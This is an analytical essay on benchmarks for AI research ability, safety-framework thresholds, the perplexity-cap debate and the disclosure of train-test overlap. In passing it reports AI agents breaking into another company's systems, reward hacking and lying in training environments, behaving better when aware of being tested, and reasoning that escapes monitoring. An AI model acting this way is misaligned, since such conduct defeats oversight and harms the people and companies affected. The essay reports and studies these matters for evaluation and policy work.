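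Another system, MLEvolve, has reached 65.3% on MLE-bench. When Brilliantov and colleagues ran it on NatureBench, it beat the published scientific result on 11% to 12% of tasks, while their plain coding agent did so on 22% to 27% with the same models.

Developers can train toward a whole group of tests too, but that takes a wider range of practice, which is more likely to be useful elsewhere. The tests have to involve different kinds of work, because ten collections of Kaggle contests would mostly reward the same habits. An evaluator could also keep the form of one test secret until developers have released their models, so that nobody could build training tasks to match it.

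## What do developers gain or lose from a high score?

A company that leads on tests of AI research such as MLE-bench or PaperBench can advertise its model to customers who need similar work done. Investors and job applicants may also take the score as a sign that the company's own research is speeding up, since agents that can train models can help build their successors. But a high score is also a reason for caution, because if AI took over most of the work of improving AI, new abilities could appear faster than people could test them. The leading developers have therefore published plans for extra precautions once their models become good enough at research.

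### What the safety frameworks count

These plans are part of safety frameworks, which describe the abilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do if a model develops them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) all cover AI research. The table describes these versions.

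| Developer | Research ability that counts | Main evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research | Overall judgement, with no fixed test | Stronger security, monitoring and reporting, with outside review; delay in some circumstances |
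| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automated tests, closer investigation and expert judgement | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | The same | Safeguards during development, with a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
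| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially sped up AI progress, or could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Regular tests with an alert level, then a fuller assessment | Tighter security and a review of the safety case, including for large-scale internal use |

Under all three frameworks, a benchmark score alone can't put a model over a threshold. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a high score on a chosen test can start a closer investigation. At OpenAI, a committee of the company's own leaders then recommends which safeguards to require. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called its framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

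Anthropic has no trigger score. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which might miss new risks or be too cautious, and began to require a positive argument that a model was well short of each threshold. Such arguments have become harder to make. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out took more subjective assessments than it would like. In a November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

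The speed part of Anthropic's threshold requires the rate of progress to double, so that two normal years of progress fit into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power, and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold increase overall. Doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold increase in a year. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In July the company added that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

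### How practice could change the answer

Training on benchmark-like tasks can still affect a threshold decision indirectly. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's evaluations under its policy have used an index that combines many public and internal benchmarks. The index relies on item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its usual form, a model with capability *C* has an expected score on benchmark *b* of

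$$P_b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C - D_b)}}$$

where *D*ᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty and *a*ᵦ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The software finds the value of *C* that best fits all the model's scores.

Suppose the index contains 20 equally weighted benchmarks, each with *a* = 1, and practice raises a model's score on one of them from 60% to 75%. Based on that benchmark alone, *C* would rise by about 0.69, but averaged over all 20 it rises by only about 0.03, equivalent to less than one percentage point on a typical benchmark. If ten of the benchmarks have the same form, and practice helps equally with all of them, *C* rises by about 0.35, equivalent to up to nine percentage points.

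Suppose a company's index normally rises by 16 points a year, and this year it rises by 33, so the rate appears to have doubled. If 5 of those points come from familiarity with the tests, the true increase is 28 points, or 1.75 times the usual rate, and the company would appear to have crossed the threshold before it actually had.

Anthropic's definition offers some protection because it also requires automated research to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. If the gain came from staff buying more Kaggle-style environments, the company could discount it. Deciding whether to discount it would be harder if AI agents had built the environments, as they did in Meta's SandMLE, because AI would then have done part of the work of raising the score.

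The opposite mistake is to underestimate a model by testing it without practice. In the earlier invented comparison, model B won medals in 40% of new contests, but in 56% after one round of practice. If a developer's alert level were 50%, B would initially score below it, even though a modest amount of further training would take it above. The experiments on small open models make this a realistic concern. Cai and colleagues' 30B model, for example, won almost twice as many medals after training on other competitions.

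A customer comparing two models should therefore discount gains from familiarity, while a safety evaluator should find out what a model could do after cheap additional training. The evaluator also has reason to accept some false alarms. If *p* is the chance that a model has a dangerous ability, *M* the cost of missing it and *c* the cost of an investigation, then investigating is worthwhile when

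$$pM > c$$

If an investigation costs $2 million and missing a real capability costs $500 million, a high score is worth investigating when the chance that it reflects real skill is above 0.4%. A developer can afford to investigate many scores that turn out to be inflated, but imposing every safeguard each time would be expensive.

### Safeguards, delay and regulation

How much a developer loses by crossing a threshold depends on what it has promised to do next, and Anthropic has changed its promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if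 careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

If a model crosses Anthropic's AI research threshold, the company still promises to delay it in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it has made a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own protections are worse than theirs. The threshold can therefore hold a company back most when it is clearly ahead, which is also when its scores are most valuable commercially.

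A developer can delay training substantially even when no threshold requires it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on recent disclosures by the two companies, Anthropic's chief executive announced in November that the company would wait at least six weeks before pretraining its next frontier model. The company planned to use the time to work on security and alignment.

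Benchmark scores are less directly connected to the law. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. But the California and New York laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a high score does not trigger them. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, were trained with less. Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A high score can still strengthen the political case for new laws.

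### Ordinary choices and deliberate distortion

A developer can end up with a misleading score without trying to mislead anyone. It may train a model on contests because they are easy to grade, then report a medal rate that partly reflects familiarity. It may also skip practice before a safety test because practice for agents is slow and expensive. Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it make several attempts or reason in writing first. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, and it disclosed the problem itself.

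It would be stronger evidence of deliberate distortion if a company advertised a model version trained on benchmark-like tasks but gave its safety evaluators a version without that training. Internal messages about keeping a score below an alert level would be more direct evidence. No public evidence shows that a leading developer has done either with tests of machine learning engineering.

Even when test results are not distorted, informed people can disagree about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported a dispute about the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was treating its newest model as High, the lower level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this attack was not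 Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another view was that Critical might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one giving deep control of an operating system. In a separate announcement about its next models, OpenAI wrote that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

Outsiders have less information for judging a model's ability to do AI research. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity, but none for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI does not define a "superhuman" research scientist, even though models already outperform people at some narrow tasks. When a developer chooses the training tasks and interprets the results, outsiders can't easily tell whether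 a mistake is honest or self-serving.

### Measures from inside the companies

Developers now also try to measure how much their models contribute to real research. These measures avoid some problems of benchmarks, since an agent gets no credit for medals in contests that don't matter to the research. They could also help audit a model's training. If Kaggle-style training sharply raised a model's medal rate but the model completed no more of the company's work than a version without that training, the training had probably built little useful skill.

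The three companies measure different things:

- Anthropic's September 2026 estimate, described earlier, was that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. This does not mean that the company is 26% of the way to replacing its researchers, because the remaining work may be much harder to automate.
- OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its success rates for different types of task, discussed earlier, show how uneven such an intern's abilities are.
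- Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

The reports are compatible because agents can do a large share of a company's tasks without speeding up improvement in its models, if progress depends on scarce computing power or on decisions that people still make. Under Anthropic's July revision, steady progress would not cross the threshold even if AI were doing much of the work.

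Internal measures give developers the same mixed incentives as benchmark scores. Investors would welcome an AI that can do an intern's work, but it would be only a few career levels below OpenAI's High threshold, which is an assistant equal to a mid-career engineer. Each company also chooses which tasks to count and how to judge success, and outsiders usually can't repeat the calculation. A company could make itself look more advanced by counting easy tasks that agents do well, or safer by emphasising the work that still needs people.

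### OpenAI's case for limits based on perplexity

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic debated a measure that does not use benchmark tasks at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives token *xᵢ* the probability *p*(*xᵢ*) after reading the ones before it, then

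$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i) \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

*L* is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69. Developers measure the loss after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, so practice on Kaggle-style tasks during reinforcement learning doesn't affect it.

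Pachocki regards prediction as the main source of a model's intelligence and most later techniques as ways of using it. On this view, a single number, perplexity, can summarise broad ability. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also argues that perplexity saturates less easily than ordinary benchmarks and can give early warning of untested abilities. Developers can also measure it before any risks from reinforcement learning arise.

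*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which developers would commit not to pass a certain level, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The milestone could be, for example, a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best released model was at 0.761 and an unreleased one at 0.732.

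OpenAI published its measurements even though they give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed this but noted that scores from different families of models are hard to compare. One reason, according to Davidmanheim, is that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. The one that divides it into 1,300 tokens has a loss per token of 0.92, while the one that uses 1,700 has a loss per token of 0.71 and appears much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, though developers would also have to agree on which text to use.

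### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most obvious is that loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. These figures, reported by 机器之心, compare loss with Anthropic's version of the capability index:

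| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. The index consists of benchmarks, so some of that gain could come from familiarity with tests. But o3's ability to reason through problems was also useful outside the tests, and a limit that ignored it would have missed a real advance.

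In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress might continue under a cap. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behaved the same way, a cap would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily transfers, especially if a cap led developers to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

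Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or test on text in a slightly unfamiliar format. None of these changes would necessarily weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a capability index is harder to lower, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, which auditors could detect.

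This argument is persuasive for models already on sale, but less so for internal ones. A developer could measure a model honestly, stay below the limit, and then train it on a few hundred more environments. Whichever index they use, evaluators would need to test again after further training, or estimate in advance how much it would add.

The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning (RL). They could start with a smaller, cheaper model and train it much harder on tasks, or even move ordinary text prediction into the later stage. Demand for RL environments, including those for machine learning engineering, would probably rise. Kaplan thinks this shift could be more dangerous than better pretraining. Anthropic uses thousands of environments, and if one rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can strengthen misbehaviour and a tendency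 to seek high scores for their own sake. Some recently reported incidents were linked to faulty environments.

Kaplan offers evidence that stronger pretraining can help, based on a comparison of four Claude models that had gone through later training at about the same time. On an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the model with the weakest pretraining scored 3.19 and the one with the strongest scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the best-scoring model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may have made it behave better.

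Pachocki's main worry, by contrast, is that as pretraining improves, models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but thinks the models used as monitors can improve too. They therefore disagree partly about which risk is growing faster, and neither company has published evidence that settles the question.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. Both companies have also committed to letting independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. They could test unreleased models and, before interpreting a model's score, ask which environments it had trained on.

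## What should developers disclose about overlap?

Evaluators inside a company can ask which environments a model trained on, but customers and most researchers depend on what the developer publishes. Train-test overlap is the extent to which a test's data also appear in a model's training data. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) checked one leading model from each of 30 developers and found enough published information about this overlap for nine.

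### Nine models out of thirty

| What the developer published | Developers |
|---|---|
| The training data | EleutherAI, Allen Institute for AI, Together AI, BigCode |
| A method and its results | OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer, Apple |
| Nothing, or too little detail | The other 21, including Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI |

These results describe models from before September 2024. The standard was low, since a developer could pass with any clearly described method, regardless of its quality. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because Google gave too few details of its method. Three of the nine developers supplied their information only after the researchers contacted them.

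Zhang and colleagues propose that developers who report a score on a public test also publish their training data or their overlap statistics for that test. They compare this to statisticians reporting confidence intervals with their results. In one of their examples, OpenAI reported strong results and no contamination for GPT-4 on programming problems from the website Codeforces. Outsiders later found that the model solved all ten of the older problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. An overlap figure published with the original score could have warned readers.

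The proposal lets each developer choose its own method, which makes figures hard to compare. The researchers first tried to organise a shared protocol, with the same benchmarks and software for everyone. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did, and the researchers blame a lack of incentives.

### What a statistic about copied text misses

An RL environment can closely resemble a test without containing any of its data. Text matching sometimes detects the resemblance by luck. For example, many questions in the LSAT, an American law school admission test, contain the 14-word phrase "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". This is long enough to trigger the usual 13-word rule, and Zhang and colleagues note that a match suggests the training data contain LSAT questions or similar ones. But two Kaggle-style tasks may have the same structure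 without sharing such a phrase, and text matching would then miss the resemblance.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that the real interest is how far a model generalizes, and that the idea of overlap could extend to "the task or domain level". They leave the choice of measure to later research.

Reinforcement learning makes the omission more serious. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compares small models trained on a benchmark's training questions with models trained on its test questions. When the models learned by imitating worked answers, those trained on the test questions scored much higher on the test. When they learned by reinforcement learning, the difference almost disappeared. A developer using reinforcement learning in that experiment could have excluded every test question and still gained about as much as one who trained on the test. Reporting zero copied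 questions would have been accurate but of little help in explaining the score. The result doesn't establish that the gain was narrow, because a model that had learned the subject would also do equally well on both sets of questions.

Other common safeguards also miss training on tasks that resemble the test. Some test makers put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data, but a newly written imitation of the test wouldn't contain the string. Outsiders can also look for signs of memorization, such as a model that completes a test question from its opening words. This check doesn't catch a model that has only practised on similar tasks, because it never saw the test's wording.

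### What developers report now

*Benchmark Contamination* summarises the checks for copying that Anthropic described in its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic filtered test material, including images, out of the training data, but accepted that some would get through. For SWE-bench, it also had a Claude model compare each bug fix with the official one and rate from 0 to 1 how likely it was to be memorized. An agent that had practised on thousands of similar bugs could still get low ratings by writing original fixes.

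The general statement on training data in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It does not mention RL environments, and the card's detailed contents list has no heading for contamination, overlap, MLE-bench or PaperBench. The card does report other tests that include machine learning work, such as FrontierSWE v2, which has 34 long tasks, including one to train a language model to play a puzzle game. Fable 5.1 averaged 0.57 out of 1 on this benchmark, up from 0.48 for Fable 5.

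Some of the other scores in the card show why readers might want to know more about the training:

| Test | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (tasks from scientific research) | 24.7 | 52.6 |
| AutomationBench (office tasks) | 17.1 | 31.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to existing software) | 80.0 | 81.2 |
| HealthBench Professional (medical questions) | 63.3 | 62.1 |

The score on scientific tasks more than doubled, while two other scores barely changed. We can't tell from the scores whether Fable 5.1 is much better at long scientific work in general or has had more practice with tasks of this form. The small change on SWE-bench Pro could mean only that the remaining problems are very hard.

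Other writers have noticed how little Anthropic publishes about training. *Behold Mythos!* listed the training data and methods of the previous models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as undisclosed. In November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covered the next card's account of training under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

When its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known security flaws, OpenAI responded to possible copying by building a new version from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra still did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that memorized answers don't explain Astra's lead, but the new tasks have the same form as the old ones, so they can't show how much practice with that form contributed.

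OpenAI's general descriptions of its training data have been as broad as Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, lists public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Readers can't tell from that list how many Kaggle-style environments, if any, OpenAI used.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate sections on training data and on the tests used to assess self-improvement. A passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first externally released OpenAI model to meet the company's High threshold for self-improvement. Readers therefore have reason to ask how closely the model's training resembled the tests behind that rating.

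Smaller developers sometimes report more. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes a model from General Reasoning that works as a team of up to nine agents. The model was trained across 147 environments, and its average on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 steps of reinforcement learning. This before-and-after comparison is more informative than a final score alone, but "held-out" does not specify how closely any of the training environments resemble the benchmarks.

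Laws on AI could eventually require more disclosure. Anthropic writes that it has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that the framework covers how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. Such an assessment gives a developer a reason to check overlap, since a misleading score could lead it to choose the wrong safeguards. But a duty to assess risk is different from a duty to publish overlap figures, which Anthropic's short description does not mention.

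### A disclosure form

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task "not a malpractice". A disclosure form should follow the same approach and ask for a description of the training, without treating resemblance as an admission of cheating. For each benchmark score, a developer could answer five questions:

1. Did anyone derive a training environment from the benchmark, or from the source of its tasks?
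2. How many training environments share the benchmark's form, and what share of training attempts used them?
3. How did the developer measure overlap, and what was the result?
4. How did the model score on tests of the same skill in a different form?
5. Where known, what did the model score before and after the relevant training?

The first question covers both the benchmark and its source because a developer could avoid MLE-bench's files and still rebuild the same contests from Kaggle.

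The second concerns the share of attempts because the number of environments can be misleading. Zarov and colleagues, for example, use software that adjusts which environments and tasks the model practises on during training. A developer might have 50 Kaggle-style environments out of 5,000, or 1%, but use them for 20% of all attempts.

In answering the third question, developers should say what any percentage is a percentage of. Ivison and colleagues report the share of training tasks that match a test task, which doesn't show how much of the test is matched. For example, if 0.5% of 20,000 training tasks match a 100-task test, those 100 matches could cover the whole test or all be copies of one question.

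"Relevant training" in the last question should include imitation as well as reinforcement learning. In the *MLExpert* experiment described earlier, imitation produced most of the gain, so a "before" score measured after imitation would have hidden that gain.

The form below is for TEV-27B, Hu and colleagues' research model, whose overlap check was described earlier. The answers mainly concern the model's score on ALE-CM, the set of computing and mathematics tasks.

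| Question | Answer for TEV-27B |
|---|---|
| Derived from the benchmark or its source? | Partly. The team used ALE-CM's published task specifications to define what each domain covers, but wrote new tasks. |
| How many share its form? | The set of 1,170 training tasks covers the same seven domains as ALE-CM. |
| Overlap method and result | No shared sequences of 13 or 8 words. As a control, the same program found 156 shared 13-word sequences between two sets of Terminal-Bench tasks. |
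| Scores on different tests | Success rates 56% and 150% higher than the starting model's on parts of Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 that the training did not target. |
| Before and after | The figures in the row above compare the model before and after training. |

The control shows that the program can find shared text where it exists. Between the training tasks and the tests, it found only shared five-word sequences from generic phrases such as "not modify files under input". The first two answers show that ALE-CM does resemble something in the training set, which someone who saw only this row might miss. The fourth answer is the best evidence of skill beyond ALE-CM, though Terminal-Bench differs only partly in form, since it also consists of command-line tasks with automatic graders.

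The team would need a new form for each benchmark. If it reported an MLE-bench score, the first answer would be a clearer yes, because the team sampled from a pool of specifications that included Kaggle contests from that benchmark. Readers would then want to know how many of the 1,170 tasks came from those contests.

Developers should also report results that get worse. *LegoEnv* reports that reinforcement learning raised a 27B model's pass rate from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by step 40. The pass rate then stopped improving, but the reward on the training environments kept rising. Another model's score on a test of multi-turn tool use fell from 63.3 to 54.1. If the paper had given only the best score, readers would not have known that training had also lowered performance.

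### Secrecy and contracts

A full list of environments would show competitors what a developer is working on and where its models are weak. The developer would reveal much less by reporting ranges. It could state whether it used fewer than 10, 10 to 99, 100 to 999, or at least 1,000 environments of a certain form, and give the share of attempts to the nearest ten percentage points.

Developers already publish some summary figures about training. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it sampled records of the model's later training for signs of distress and estimated that broken or impossible tasks caused only about 1% of the distress. The card also has a section on reward hacking and lying in RL environments. The share of attempts spent on Kaggle-style tasks would be more useful to competitors than the cause of a model's distress, so companies have more reason to withhold it.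 But OpenAI and Anthropic have released commercially sensitive pretraining losses when they wanted to influence a debate about safety.

Contracts with suppliers may forbid a developer from naming the supplier or describing the tasks. Reporting the overlap as a range would do neither, though a very strict contract might prohibit even that. The developer also may not know where a task came from, which is a harder problem. A supplier could have generated it from an MLE-bench contest by changing the subject and the data. Future contracts could require suppliers to declare the source of each task. For older purchases, a developer that has to give a number may write zero, so "unknown" should be an acceptable answer.

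### Cost and the choice of measure

Comparing training environments with benchmark tasks costs much less than buying the environments. Suppose a developer uses a language model to compare each of 5,000 environments with all 75 MLE-bench competitions, for a total of 375,000 pairs. If each comparison uses 4,000 tokens at $10 per million, the total cost is $15,000. At the usual prices reported earlier, the environments would have cost between $1 million and $10 million.

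Before-and-after scores can cost much more. A developer that has kept a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning only has to test that copy, though running MLE-bench even once takes a lot of computing power. This comparison shows the combined effect of all the training environments. To isolate the effect of the Kaggle-style ones, the developer would have to repeat the training without them, which may be too expensive for its largest models. It could instead run the experiment on a smaller model and say so.

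A developer could also choose a measure of similarity that is almost certain to return zero. One remedy is a control like the one Hu and colleagues used. A benchmark's owner could go further and publish ten pairs of tasks, ranging from a disguised copy to two unrelated problems, and ask every developer to run their measure on them. If a measure gives the disguised copy a score of zero, then a zero for the training set is little evidence that it doesn't overlap with the benchmark.

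Selective reporting would be a problem even with a good measure. Suppose training has no effect on ten dissimilar tests, and each measured change has a standard error of 3 points. The largest of the ten changes will on average be a gain of about 1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points. A developer that reported only that test would appear to have found transfer. Developers could prevent this by naming the tests before training or letting someone else choose them.

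### Outside auditors and private tasks

An auditor could check a developer's answers without publishing any of the tasks. The auditor would draw training attempts at random from the company's records, because a list prepared by the company might leave some out. If 1% of attempts used Kaggle-style tasks, the chance that a sample of 300 would contain none is

$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

A few hundred attempts would therefore usually be enough to expose a false claim that the model had no such practice. The auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether the developer's range was correct. The auditor would need more access than many outside tests require, since an evaluator can run a model without seeing its training records. The auditor would also have to trust that those records were complete.

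Benchmark owners without access to training records could still write private tasks, run every developer's model on them, and check whether each model's lead on the public benchmark remains. The private tasks would need a different format, or they would have the same limitation as OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench. If a lead shrank, the owner still wouldn't know whether the cause was familiarity with the public benchmark or a real weakness in the kind of work the new tasks required. Answers to the first two questions on the form would help distinguish these explanations.

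Private tests also require trust in whoever runs them. Zhang and colleagues warn that unless the owner shares the test with a trusted third party, everyone else has to accept one organisation's judgement that it is valid. This would be a particular concern with MLE-bench because its owner, OpenAI, competes with the other developers whose models it would test.
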